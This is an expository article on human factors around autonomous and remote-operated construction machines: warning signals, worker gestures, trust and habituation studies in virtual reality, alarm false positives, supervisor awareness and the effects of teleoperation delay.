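To know what a machine will do next, a surveyor on foot needs a signal of intention, such as an arrow or a lit arc on the ground showing where the bucket will go. A driver's nod also conveys awareness, meaning that the driver has seen the surveyor. On the Scania AXL, a concept truck without a cab, an LED strip indicates that the truck has detected objects around it. Teller and colleagues' robotic forklift, built in 2010, used lights, speakers and a display to signal its state, its next action and its awareness of bystanders.

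With awareness signals, a worker who gets no light can also tell that the machine may have missed them, but only if they know that the light should come on. A lit strip doesn't guarantee that the machine will stop. If two people stand in the same direction from the machine, each could think the light is meant for them when the machine has detected only one.

An intention signal has to come early enough for workers to act on it. Someone standing two metres inside the reach of an excavator's bucket needs 1.25 seconds to walk out at 1.6 metres a second. If noticing and understanding the signal takes another 1.5 seconds, the signal has to start nearly three seconds before the swing. An excavator that paused for three seconds before each of the two swings in a 20-second loading cycle would take 26 seconds per cycle, or 30% longer.

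Software can avoid most of this delay because it can plan the swing and start the signal while the bucket is still filling. Few drivers could give that much notice of every movement. But if the bucket hits a boulder and the software changes the plan to dig again, the arc on the ground is wrong, and people who see this happen a dozen times a day will take the arc less seriously.

### Ways of showing the next movement

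| Signal | What it can show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Light strip around the machine | The direction of a person it has detected | Mud, low sun, two people standing in line |
| Screen on the machine | Arrows, symbols or words | Glare, dust, people who are facing away or can't read the language |
| Light projected on the ground | The path or arc of the next movement | Sunshine, puddles, uneven soil, dust in the beam |
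| Horn or beeper | That movement is about to start | Noise, ear defenders, several machines sounding at once |
| Augmented-reality headset | The machine's path, drawn over the wearer's view | Bright sky, dirty lenses, position errors, visitors without one |
| Vibrating vest or wristband | That a machine is close | Vibrating hand tools, flat batteries, visitors without one |

Projection looks attractive because it puts the warning on the ground that people need to avoid, but sunlight is its main problem. If a bright 5,000-lumen projector drew a band 30 centimetres wide along a 60-degree arc, ten metres from the excavator's centre of rotation, the band would cover about three square metres and receive roughly 1,600 lux. Full sunshine delivers about 100,000 lux, so the band would be 1.6% brighter than the soil beside it, and nobody would see it on churned-up ground. On a cloudy day at 10,000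 lux, the difference would be 16%. On a site floodlit to 50 lux, the band would be more than thirty times brighter than its surroundings. Projection is therefore promising for night work, tunnels and building interiors, but weak in daylight, when most earthworks take place.

A headset could receive the machine's plan by radio and draw the same arc in the wearer's view. It must track exactly where the wearer is looking, because an error of a few degrees puts the arc in the wrong place. Vibration works in noise and wherever the worker is looking, but a single buzz doesn't show where the machine is or which way to step. The Ulm study's conclusion counts against both, since encounters between workers and delivery trucks are brief and the researchers want them to need as little equipment and preparation as possible.

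Sound reaches people who are facing away. ISO recommends that autonomous machines be able to give the same audible warnings as the site's ordinary machines for starting the engine, preparing to move and moving, such as a set number of horn blasts before an action and a repeating beep during travel. Workers then don't have to learn new sounds, but they also can't tell from a beep behind them whether the approaching machine is driverless.

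Sound from a single source drops by about 20 decibels with each tenfold increase in distance, so an alarm of 100 decibels at one metre is about 80 decibels at ten metres. A worker using a plate compactor, which is louder than that, probably won't hear it.

Making the alarm louder or more frequent also has a drawback. An excavator that loads trucks in 20-second cycles swings twice per cycle, or 360 times an hour, and people stop responding to a horn that sounds on every swing. A supplier could make the horn sound only when someone is inside the swing arc, so that it is rare enough to notice. But the horn would then depend on the same detector as the emergency stop, so a mechanic the detector misses would get neither a warning nor a stop. A light that comes on before every swing does not depend on detection, and people can tolerate it more often than a horn because it is quieter. It is probably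 better to use both, with the light coming on before every swing and the horn sounding only when the machine detects someone.

### What experiments have found

The most relevant experiment on choosing between signals is a Swedish student thesis on autonomous and remotely operated construction machines, *A Virtual Reality-Based Study of Dependable Human-Machine Interfaces for Communication between Humans*. Participants in virtual reality compared a projection, a display, an LED strip and sound. They preferred projection as a single signal, projection with sound as a pair, and projection, sound and the display as a set of three.

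These are preferences, and the signal people like may not be the one that gets them out of the way fastest. Virtual reality also makes projection look better than it would on site, because a programmer can make a virtual arc as bright as necessary, while a real one has to be visible in sunlight. The thesis lists a more realistic environment and machine behaviour as future work. The preference for adding sound seems more likely to carry over to real sites, because people aren't always looking.

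Arntz, Eimler and Hoppe (2021), in *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication*, measured behaviour as well as opinion, but with a factory robot. Eighty people, mostly students of computing and engineering, took turns with a robot arm in virtual reality to assemble pin-back buttons in nine steps. For half of them, the robot had three added communication channels, including a text panel with guidance and explanations. This group collided with the arm less often, made more buttons and felt safer than the group without the added channels, and all three differences were statistically significant.

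Speed and safety improved together, which matters to contractors who expect signals to slow the work down. The result probably transfers best to jobs with a similar rhythm, such as an excavator lowering a pipe, waiting for the crew to align it and then letting go. There, everyone is already watching the machine and the order of steps is fixed. The result transfers poorly to a surveyor who walks past an excavator while thinking about a marker post. The participants also faced no dust or glare, and they knew that a virtual arm couldn't hurt them.

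A much larger body of research deals with driverless road vehicles. According to the Ulm study, most of it tests a single situation, a pedestrian crossing the street in front of the vehicle. Studies have found that signals from the vehicle have benefits, such as greater trust when deciding whether to cross, but people can trust the signals too much, and it is unclear how well the signals work with many vehicles at once. Such signals may not be enough for a ground worker, who may spend all day beside an excavator that moves forwards, backwards and in circles, whereas a pedestrian deals for a few seconds with a vehicle travelling along a lane.

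Even for road vehicles, regulators haven't settled on a light to mark automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that a United Nations working group thought something other than light signals might meet the safety need and recommended that regulators keep following the research. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) offers design guidance for visual signals on driverless vehicles. Its scope includes ports, terminals and pits, according to *road vehicles ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles*, a page from BSI, Britain's standards body. The guidance assumes that driverless vehicles will have a unique design, but a retrofitted excavator looks like an ordinary one.

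Signals that show what a machine will do have developed faster for simple movements such as reversing. In June 2026, following a change in international rules, MLIT began to allow road vehicles to project a pattern onto the ground behind them while reversing. The ministry expects this to prevent accidents. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a UN amendment that makes the chevron the basic shape for projected direction indicators. Construction suppliers could reasonably copy these patterns, because dump trucks that travel on public roads may bring them onto sites anyway, and workers would then have only one set of shapes to learn. A slewing excavator would still need its own pattern.

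### When workers signal to the machine

Workers also need to tell machines what to do. *LS-HAR* (2024), a paper on recognising human actions in video, describes how workers outside a machine instruct its driver, for example by extending both hands and bending the elbows to signal the machine forward. The paper introduces VolvoConstAct, a public set of examples from a range of construction environments, to help software learn such signals. Software trained on such examples assigns each movement to one of a fixed list of actions. Poor visibility and bad weather make it harder to recognise actions, as they do for detecting people.

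People don't all use the same gestures. In the Ulm workshop, one driver backed a truck into a warehouse while two others acted as instructors. One instructor used six kinds of gesture and the other five, with only three in common. To show a direction, one pointed a finger and the other stretched out an arm. The researchers suggest starting from the gestures people already use, because long-standing habits are hard to change.

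The gestures were also short. The only stop signal in the demonstration, both hands raised, lasted one second. A roller travelling at 6 km/h covers 1.7 metres in that time, and a recogniser that needs most of a gesture to classify it would react only at the end.

At two gestures per delivery, as on the German sites, 40 deliveries a day would produce 80 gestures, and a recogniser that gets 95% of them right would misread four. A machine that stops when the worker meant it to come closer only wastes time, but one that comes closer when the worker meant it to stop is dangerous. Designers can therefore make the machine require less certainty to stop than to move, so that it treats any unclear gesture as a stop.

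The researchers recorded guides walking ahead to show the way almost as often as they recorded gestures. A driver follows the guide at a distance that both judge by eye. A driverless truck that stops whenever someone is within five metres can follow only a guide who stays further ahead than that, and it stops if the guide slows down and the gap closes. If the supplier makes an exception for guides, the truck has to distinguish a guide from a labourer who happens to be walking the same way.

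### When two people signal at once

A signaller may be waving a driverless truck back towards a trench when a labourer on the other side raises both hands because a colleague has stepped behind the truck. A driver who saw both signals would stop. Software should too, so it has to obey a stop signal from anyone, as American crane rules already require of operators.

A truck should obey a signal to move only from the person in charge of it. Otherwise, a labourer waving to a friend could set it off, as could a signaller directing the truck next to it. Drivers judge whether a signal is meant for them by where the person is looking. A machine needs another way to identify who is in charge, such as a tag or handheld device paired with that truck. A coloured vest is simpler, but two people may be wearing one. When one signaller takes over from another, the site has to make sure the first has given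 up control before the second takes it, and the truck should wait if nobody has control.

The Ulm researchers call for communication in both directions, which a confirmation step can provide. The truck recognises a gesture, displays an arrow for the movement it is about to make, and waits for the signaller to confirm. If signallers overlook one wrong arrow in 20, the four misreadings a day in the earlier example lead to one wrong movement every five days. That is still too often for a truck backing towards a trench with people in it, so the person-detecting stop has to work as well. The arrow must also show whose signal the truck is answering. If two people are waving and one arrow lights up, both may confirm it, each believing the truck is following their own instruction.

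## Do workers stay alert around machines they trust?

An arrow on a truck or a horn before a machine swings helps only people who pay attention to it. Whether they do depends partly on how much they trust the machine and how often they have been near it without being hurt.

### Too little trust and too much

Suppose a roller makes 29 false stops a shift, as in the earlier lidar example. By the second day the crew decides the sensor is useless, and someone switches off the automatic stop until the layer is finished. A labourer who was elsewhere that morning doesn't know this and walks behind the roller, expecting it to stop.

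In Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *How virtual reality can help robots in the construction industry*, the engineering professor Burcin Becerik-Gerber says that workers who don't trust robots will make mistakes or avoid working with them. Avoiding a robot is often the safe choice, but not if it means walking further beside live traffic or drilling a ceiling by hand.

Workers can also trust a machine too much. For example, a surveyor who has seen an excavator stop for her fifty times might set up her tripod inside its swing arc because walking round would take longer. If nothing happens, she may do it again the next day.

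Researchers in this field usually define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. The definition comes from a 2004 paper by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, and *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021) adopts it. The surveyor is uncertain because she can't inspect the software, and vulnerable because the bucket could kill her.

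Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They also ask whether trust changes as capability changes, and whether it is specific to particular functions and moments. A surveyor with well-calibrated trust would trust the excavator to stop for an adult standing in clear air, trust it less to stop for someone kneeling behind a spoil heap, and less still when trucks are raising dust. A general feeling that the machine is "pretty safe" would be poorly calibrated even if it were right on average.

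A worker can't learn from experience alone how often a machine will fail to stop for her. By the rule of thumb used earlier for deaths, fifty successful stops in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 6%, and a thousand rule out only rates above 0.3%. Suppose the stop fails once in 10,000 times and she steps into the arc ten times a shift for 250 shifts. She then has about a 78% chance of getting through the year without a failure, which would make the habit seem harmless. She needs the supplier to tell her what the machine tends to miss.

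Trust can also fall faster than it builds, as it did when Alhaji and colleagues had 32 people take apart vehicle batteries with a virtual robot arm in mixed reality. Accurate spoken feedback preserved people's trust when the robot was unreliable and made no difference when it worked well. An excavator that announced "dust on left camera" might therefore keep people's trust while telling them when to rely on it less. A quick fall in trust after a failure is useful if the failure is a near miss that everyone sees, but when failures are very rare, the first one anybody notices may injure someone.

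### How quickly people stop looking

Habituation is the fading of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly without harm. Unlike trust, it doesn't require the person to form an opinion about the machine.

The clearest measurements come from a series of virtual-reality experiments that began at Texas A&M University. In *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment* (Kim, Anderson and Ahn, 2021), 32 construction and engineering students swept debris off a virtual road using a real broom with motion controllers attached. A street sweeper kept approaching from behind, beeping, and turned back each time before it reached them. Dump trucks passed in the next lane. Half the students had worked on a construction site, and all had just watched a safety video and been told to watch for equipment.

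An eye tracker in the headset recorded whether each student looked back at the sweeper on each approach, and how far away it was at that moment. That distance shrank by about 2.3% of the person's own range with every minute. For someone whose glances ranged from 8.5 to 18.1 metres, an example the paper uses, the distance would shrink by about 4.4 metres over 20 minutes. If the sweeper were travelling at 6 km/h, that person would have over two and a half seconds less to react. Time explained only 16% of the variation in distance, so people differed a great deal.

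When a student had ignored the sweeper more than 11 times, it ran them over unless they stepped out of the lane. Students who were hit heard crash sounds and felt their controllers vibrate. A truck also swerved into the lane after about 15 minutes. In the first session, 24 of the 32 students had an accident.

Most of those students said afterwards that they had been concentrating on the debris and believed the vehicles were moving normally. Until then, the sweeper had always turned back. A driverless machine with a good automatic stop similarly comes close and halts without doing harm, so people might learn not to look. This is an inference, because the experiment simulated ordinary vehicles, but it is a strong reason to expect habituation around rollers and haul trucks that repeat the same route all day.

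Students are a poor stand-in for people who have spent years beside these machines. In *Virtual accident curb risk habituation in workers by restoring sensory responses*, Kim, Grégoire and colleagues (2023) ran a similar task with road workers from an American contractor, recruiting 35 and analysing data from 31. After a grace period of ten approaches, the virtual sweeper struck anyone who had missed three of the last five. It struck 20 of the 31. These 20 became slower to look round with each approach, at nearly four times the rate of the other 11, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

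*Road Construction Workers’ Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness* (Kim, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports 21 virtual accidents among 33 workers. Both papers describe 35 recruits with the same average age and the same split of men and women, so they almost certainly describe one group, and their results shouldn't count as two confirmations. The workers averaged nearly five years' experience, and all had taken a 10-hour or 30-hour safety course. Experience made no detectable difference to how often they looked.

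The workers filled in a questionnaire that includes a ten-point scale for how easily a person gets bored, and each extra point nearly doubled the odds of a virtual accident. The statistical model classified 24 of the 33 workers correctly (73%), but simply predicting an accident for everybody would have been right for 21. An improvement of three workers is too small to justify keeping people away from machines because of their boredom scores.

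The researchers chose sweeping because it absorbs attention and would speed up habituation enough to fit into a single session. Real work has more interruptions, so a crew on a real road might take days or months to show the same decline, or might never show it.

### Whether a virtual accident restores attention

Both groups came back after a week. The students who had been through an accident now looked back on 70% of approaches, up from 38%, a large effect (Cohen's *d* = 1.22). The eight who had avoided an accident went from 71% to 78%, a change small enough to be chance. Attention still faded during the second session, but more slowly for those who had been hit, at 1.4% of their range per minute compared with 2.2% for the others.

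The virtual accident didn't make the students safe. Ten of the 24 had another accident in the second session, and six of the eight who had avoided one in the first session had one too.

The gain was larger among the road workers. The 20 workers the sweeper had struck looked back about 62 percentage points more often (*d* = 3.08), and they no longer slowed down as the session went on. The other 11 showed no significant change.

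These effects are probably real, but their size is doubtful because the program chose whom to strike based on their inattention. People picked for an unusually low score tend to do better the next time even without any intervention. A fairer test would strike a random half of everyone who had stopped looking and compare the two halves a week later. The people who had been struck also knew that this sweeper could attack them, so it was sensible to watch it closely in the same virtual street. That may be weak evidence of how they behave beside a real one.

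Kim and colleagues tried to avoid the second problem by recording the workers' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They played a real reversing alarm and a matched noise 200 times each and compared the responses to the two sounds in the 19 workers with usable recordings. Before the training, an early part of the brain's response was weaker for the alarm than for the noise (*d* = 0.70). After the training, the difference had almost disappeared (*d* = 0.13). The researchers attributed the weaker response to long exposure to alarms at work, and took the change as evidence that one vivid experience can undo the effect of months or years of exposure.

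That conclusion is stronger than the design allows. The second recording came straight after the second virtual session, which was full of alarms and included a dump truck that backed into the participant's lane. The recovered response might reflect the previous few minutes as much as the accident a week before. A comparison group that did both sessions without an accident would have helped to separate the two effects.

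### Why false alarms wear people down

Designers usually set alarms to go off easily, because a missed danger can kill someone while a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. But since real dangers are rare, most of the alarms workers hear are likely to be false.

Suppose a machine passes a worker 1,000 times and one of those passes is dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of dangers will almost certainly sound for that one. If it also sounds on 2% of the 999 safe passes, the worker hears about 20 false alarms and one correct one. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

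| Dangerous passes | Dangers caught | Safe passes that set off an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2% | 1 in 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 1 in 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.2% | 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 2% | 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 2% | 1 in 203 |

Cutting false alarms makes the alarm much more believable, while catching more dangers makes little difference. In the last row, the contractor makes the site ten times safer by moving footpaths and slowing the machines. The same alarm then becomes about ten times less believable, so workers have more reason to ignore it.

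A detector that catches fewer dangers could protect more people if workers respond to its alarms more often, as this example with invented response rates shows. Suppose one detector catches 99% of dangers, but only one in 21 of its alarms is right. If workers act on 60% of those alarms, it protects them in 59% of dangers. A cruder detector catches 90% of dangers but sounds on only 0.2% of safe passes, so about one in three of its alarms is right. If workers act on 90% of those alarms, it protects them in 81% of dangers.

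Unlike workers who hear repeated alarms, automatic brakes respond the same way each time. It therefore makes sense to set the automatic stop to trigger more readily than the alarm, but only within limits, because needless stops cost money and tempt people to switch the system off.

One remedy is to leave out alarms for hazards that workers have already noticed. Chan, Louis and Albert (2020), in *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings*, attached a cone-shaped sensor to the head of a virtual mannequin to represent its field of view, and counted the alarms that were unnecessary because the machine was already in sight. They then tried a prototype on a person, using equipment that sent the person's position and direction of view to a virtual copy of the surroundings. If workers look at the machine on 70% of passes, such a system would cut the 21 alarms in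 the example to about six.

One in 21 alarms would still be right, assuming people look equally often at safe and dangerous passes, but the alarms that still sounded would go to people with their backs turned. A worker who faced a machine while thinking about something else would get no alarm, so the machine's automatic stop should not depend on where people are looking.

As another remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest varying the alarm sounds in random order so that no single sound becomes familiar. Some older research supports this, finding that a response that has faded recovers when the stimulus changes. But varying the sounds conflicts with the need for signals that a new delivery driver understands at once. A supplier could perhaps vary the pitch and keep the rhythm, but that would need testing.

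### Feeling safe beside a robot

In experiments on working beside construction robots, researchers mostly measure trust by asking people how they feel. *Enhancing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Collaborative Construction Using Immersive Virtual Environments* (You, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared groups of people who worked beside a virtual robot with and without a separation between their work areas. Both the human and the robot laid bricks, and the separation was a stack of blocks, according to the University of Michigan's *Virtual reality job trials for collaborative robots*.

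People felt safer when their work area was separated from the robot's. The researchers attributed this to greater trust in the robot and a stronger sense of being on a team with it. Those who felt safer were also more willing to work with the robot in future. The result is slightly surprising, since a barrier might be expected to make a robot feel less like a teammate. It suggests that contractors needn't worry that separating people from machines will cause distrust.

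The result doesn't show that anyone was safer. A stack of blocks marks a boundary, but it may not stop a robot arm. If traffic cones around an excavator make a labourer comfortable enough to work with his back to it, he trusts the machine more, but it can reach him as easily as before. Arntz and colleagues' factory experiment was more informative because it also counted collisions.

The wider research on people working beside robots has the same weakness. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies of collaborative robots in manufacturing (robots built to work beside people without a fence). All but two took place in laboratories. Of the 1,031 participants, the studies identified 61 as workers and 436 as students or researchers, and gave no occupation for 514. At least 6% were therefore workers,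 but the true share is unknown.

Bassi and colleagues found that these robots can reduce physical fatigue and make jobs more satisfying, but can also cause stress. The robot's speed, closeness and ease of use, along with the complexity of the task, all affect how people feel and how hard they have to think. These factors seem likely to matter on building sites too, where machines are bigger and the work changes more often.

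Some of the stress came from worry about losing jobs, which complicates the idea of calibrated trust. A plasterer who trusts a drywall robot's sensors may still avoid it because he fears his employer plans to replace him. Better sensors won't change his mind, and a questionnaire that asks only whether he trusts the robot could lead researchers to mistake his worry about his job for doubt about the machine's safety.

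### How far virtual reality predicts behaviour

Much of this evidence comes from headsets, so it matters whether people behave the same way in one.

In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) had thirty people, aged 19 to 78, tour a small art gallery guided by Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen and no arms. They met the robot either in person, in virtual reality or on a screen with a gamepad. On a trust questionnaire scored out of 100, the real robot averaged 84, the screen version 82 and the virtual reality version 79. The differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that virtual reality and screens are both usable for such research.

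With about ten people in each setting, the test had only a 15.5% chance of detecting a difference in trust as large as the one observed, so the result is compatible with either no difference or a fairly large one.

On the way to the first painting, people followed the real robot at 74 centimetres and the virtual one at 98. They followed the screen version at almost two metres, partly because some of them had never used a gamepad. The gap between the real and virtual robots counts as a difference by the looser threshold the researchers set for that comparison. At the paintings, that gap was never more than 11 centimetres. People seem to need a few minutes in a headset before they keep realistic distances, so an experiment that measures only the first encounter could make them look more cautious than they are.

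We can't learn from a small museum robot how close a labourer will stand to a 20-tonne excavator, but a test of alarms in real work zones is more relevant. In *Work Zone Safety*, Zhang, Ergan and Ozbay ran the same study in virtual and real roadworks, with 31 participants and more than 90 trials. People took about 2.5 seconds to respond to an alarm in both settings, and were slightly quicker in the real one.

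That agreement is encouraging for research on reaction times. The figure should concern designers, though, because a roller at 6 km/h travels more than four metres in 2.5 seconds. In the earlier example, the signal before a swing would have to start nearly four seconds before the bucket moves instead of three.

Reaction time is probably the easiest result to transfer from a virtual-reality headset to a real site, because a person who has agreed to respond to an alarm does so in either place. Risk-taking is harder to transfer. The worst outcome in a headset is a crash sound and some vibration, so people may take chances they wouldn't take near a real machine. But people who know that researchers are watching may also be more careful than on a normal workday. Questionnaires about trust don't show which effect is larger.

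### What training has changed

Conventional training hadn't prevented habituation in the road workers, since all of them had taken a safety course and most were still hit by the virtual sweeper. Such courses are useful for teaching people what the hazards are, but a habituated worker usually knows the hazard and has stopped checking for it.

Training doesn't guarantee better knowledge either. A French study, *Using a Virtual Reality Tool to Provide Primary Prevention Training*, cites an experiment in which 30 construction-management students trained with 360-degree panoramas of sites identified only 30% of the hazards. The French researchers gave construction workers a virtual-reality session at the end of their routine medical check-ups, which changed how capable the workers felt of preventing risks. Check-ups are a practical way to reach workers, since all French employees have them. But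 workers who feel more capable than they are could be in more danger around machinery.

The best evidence that training changes behaviour outdoors comes from Texas A&M University. *Can virtual reality and AI help construction workers avoid accidents?* (2026) reports that workers who had done the virtual training spent more time looking towards approaching traffic when they returned to live highway work zones. Namgyun Kim, who leads the research, says the training can now be called effective in changing real-world behaviour.

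The announcement leaves out how many workers took part and how much more they looked. The workers were also watching road vehicles, which they already had good reason to fear, rather than a machine that had stopped for them every day for a month. According to ASME's *Immersive Tech on the Alert*, the team measured the effects one to two weeks after training, and Kim agrees that longer studies are needed. A later version of the training added a mild electric jolt at the moment of the virtual accident to make it more memorable.

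The cost of the training depends on how long its effect lasts. A session in the road-worker study took about an hour. A contractor with 200 workers and four headsets would need 50 hours to train everyone once, and would pay for 200 hours of labour. Monthly sessions would take 2,400 hours of labour a year, more than one full-time job. Kim thinks a single memorable experience will make frequent refreshers unnecessary, and a follow-up after six months would test this.

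He is also developing a cheaper approach that needs no virtual building site. A worker photographs the work area, software identifies hazards in the picture, and an augmented-reality display shows a simulated accident there, such as a fall through an unprotected opening. This suits holes and edges because they don't move, but a photograph of an excavator doesn't show where its bucket will be in two seconds. Zhou's tests also suggest that software may flag any worker pictured with an excavator, however far apart they are.

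None of these trials taught people about machines that detect people, and a course for driverless sites would have to. In the Texas simulations, the sweeper suddenly behaved abnormally, which teaches people to watch machines in general. Around a driverless excavator, a more useful scene would show the machine stopping correctly for someone standing in the open, then swinging through the place where the trainee is kneeling behind a spoil heap. Trainers could base such scenes on failures in the supplier's own tests. They could then ask each person to mark on a site plan where they would and wouldn't rely on the machine to stop, and compare the marks with the detector's actual coverage.

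## What must a supervisor see, and how many machines can one person watch?

The road workers who stopped looking back at the virtual street sweeper had learned that usually nothing happens. A supervisor of driverless machines learns the same thing from further away, mostly through cameras, and often while watching several machines.

Driving an excavator keeps the driver informed about the site without extra effort. The driver has to look at the trench, judge the soil and adjust the levers to place the bucket, and so ends each loading cycle knowing how deep the cut is, where the truck is and who is walking nearby. A supervisor can start, watch and stop an autonomous excavator without knowing any of these things.

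When a machine needs help, its supervisor may not know what a driver would have noticed while operating it. Suppose a supervisor is watching three excavators and one halts beside a manhole. A driver would already know that the pipe crew had moved closer ten minutes earlier and that the last two bucketloads had come up wet. The supervisor has to find this out from a screen while the other two excavators keep digging.

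### Out of the loop

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws mostly on process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. She cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

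Taking over is harder still if it happens rarely. People who seldom drive lose skill, yet a supervisor has to step in only when conditions are unusual, which takes more skill than driving on an ordinary day. Suppose a supervisor takes over an excavator twice a week for five minutes each time. Over 48 weeks that is eight hours of driving, or about one shift a year, nearly all of it on ground the software could not handle. One of Bainbridge's ironies is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to take over.

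Mica Endsley, who also developed the three-level account of situational awareness, tested the idea with Kiris in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People did a navigation task with a computer adviser at one of five levels of automation. They made every decision themselves at the lowest level, and the computer made every decision at the highest. At the levels in between, the computer gave advice, acted with the person's consent, or acted unless the person objected. Then the adviser failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

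After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had been making the decisions themselves. The delay was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris also measured situational awareness and found that people working with automation perceived the information about as well as the others but understood it less well. They attributed this to the change from working with information to passively receiving it.

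The experiment involved decisions on a screen, with no machine moving and nobody at risk, so the size of the delay doesn't transfer to a building site, though the pattern probably does. A supervisor could see every truck and every bucketload and still not understand the overall situation, and a clearer camera picture wouldn't fix that.

### What a remote operator loses

A supervisor can sometimes help a halted machine by approving a new plan. Otherwise someone has to drive it, and a supervisor who drives it from a control room becomes a remote operator. Japanese engineers have studied remote operators for years because contractors in Japan used remote-controlled machines in the 1990s to clear debris after the eruption of Mount Unzen.

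Hashimoto, Yamauchi and colleagues (2022), in *無人化施工における施工効率低下要因の検討*, tried to find out which of the things a remote operator loses matter most. Four drivers with 20 to 44 years' experience, but none of remote work, used a 12-tonne excavator to travel to an object, grip it, move it and set it down. They started in the cab, using their own eyes. They then repeated the task four times over, and each time the researchers changed one thing:

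| What changed | Change in task time, as a share of the time in the cab |
|---|---|
| Camera pictures in a headset replaced the direct view | 33 to 94 points longer |
| The driver left the cab for a copy of its seat and levers, and so lost vibration, tilt and sound | Between 2 points shorter and 10 longer |
| Monitors replaced the headset | Between 10 points shorter and 11 longer |
| A joystick controller replaced the copied levers | 23 to 105 points longer |

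By the last stage, the drivers took 2.2 times as long on average as they had in the cab. The change in view slowed them slightly more than the change in controls.

Vibration and sound made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the remark by Gravis's Dominic Jud that skilled operators read the ground through engine strain and vibration, but the drivers were gripping an object, not digging in hard soil. Hashimoto and colleagues say these cues may matter more on rough ground or when breaking rock. The study had only four drivers, all of whom went through the stages in the same order. One could not tolerate the headset, and another managed only one run with it. The results still show that the view and the controls both matter a great deal, but they don't firmly establish which matters more.

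A remote operator working from a camera picture loses depth perception, because the picture is flat, and has a narrower view than a driver in the cab. The usual camera on a remote-controlled excavator covers about 90 degrees horizontally and 60 vertically. People see detail in a much smaller area than that, but they notice objects over about 100 degrees horizontally and 130 vertically. A driver in the cab can therefore watch the bucket and still notice a labourer stepping up to the track, while a remote operator watching the same bucket may not see the track.

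### What delay does

The signal from a remote lever takes time to reach the machine. *無人化施工における通信遅延と通信周期が施工効率に与える影響の分析と改善提案*, written before 4G phone networks arrived, reports measurements of how this delay affects work with a real excavator. Hayashi, Tamura and Miki, engineers at the phone company NTT Docomo and the contractor Fujita, had an operator with seven years of remote experience dig a pit five metres by four and one metre deep. They sent his commands by cable and added a fixed delay.

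| Condition | Time to dig | Soil moved | Work rate compared with the cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cab | 7 min 14 s | 19.4 m³ | 100% |
| Remote, no added delay | 11 min 7 s | 19.9 m³ | 66% |
| Remote, 100 ms added | 11 min 54 s | 19.2 m³ | 60% |
| Remote, 350 ms added | 13 min 51 s | 16.4 m³ | 44% |

A delay of a third of a second cut the operator's remaining work rate by a third. It also seems to have made him less accurate, since he dug 3.6 cubic metres less than the 20 the pit should have yielded. The trial had one operator and did not measure workload, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the direction of the effect is clear.

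The radio link causes only part of the lag that an operator feels. Even in the cab, about 300 milliseconds pass between moving a lever and the cylinder starting to move, because oil takes time to flow. The radio equipment then in common use added about 100 milliseconds on the link and another 100 in the receiver, so removing the link delay would cut the total lag only from about 500 milliseconds to 400. The operator worked at 57% of the cab rate with that equipment and at 66% with no link delay, so faster communications alone would recover less than a quarter of the lost work rate.

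Longer delays change how people work. In *Exploratory study on time-delayed excavator teleoperation in virtual lunar construction simulation*, Seo, Gupta and Ham gave 36 students ten minutes to lift two rocks into a truck with a virtual excavator. In some sessions the excavator responded three seconds late, as it would if someone on Earth were driving it on the Moon. Everyone moved both rocks without the delay, but only 12 students did with it, and nine moved none. The average time for the first rock rose from 96 seconds to 395.

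The students made about as many lever movements as before to pick up a rock, but waited four seconds between movements instead of 1.4. They made a small movement, watched what happened, and then made the next. Eye tracking suggested that they also looked at a narrower area. On a building site, an operator whose eyes stay on the bucket while waiting for it to respond would be less likely to notice someone walking in from the side.

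Skill helped the students cope with delay. Those who later moved both rocks had bumped into things 1.6 times on average before any delay was added, compared with 5.1 times for those who moved none. This is another reason for supervisors to keep practising, although the students were beginners and the test was short.

Sites on Earth should not have three-second delays, so delays under half a second matter more. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), ten people drove a small mobile robot. The first statistically significant drops in their speed and accuracy came at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds, and they seemed to slow down deliberately to keep control. Software may not compensate like this. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), an automatic lane-keeping program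 drove a simulated vehicle using delayed images. It kept its lane well at delays up to about 150 milliseconds, but rarely finished the course at delays above 225 milliseconds.

A contractor can't assume that a 200-millisecond delay is safe, because the effect of delay depends on the task. An excavator lifting a pipe above a crew needs a shorter delay than a dozer pushing soil across an empty field. The practical rule is to measure the total delay between moving the lever and seeing the machine respond on screen, and to set the machine's speed accordingly.

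### Views and controls that helped

Moteki, Hashimoto and Kajita (2016), in *操縦装置と画像システムによる油圧ショベル遠隔操作の作業効率改善*, tested whether better controls and camera views could make remote excavator operation more efficient. Ten operators did a standard task ten times in each set-up. With joysticks and one camera on the machine, they took 2.3 times as long as in the cab. Using four cameras to fill their peripheral vision made them faster, and so did a copy of the cab's seat and levers. With both, they reached about 60% of the in-cab work rate, up from 43%.

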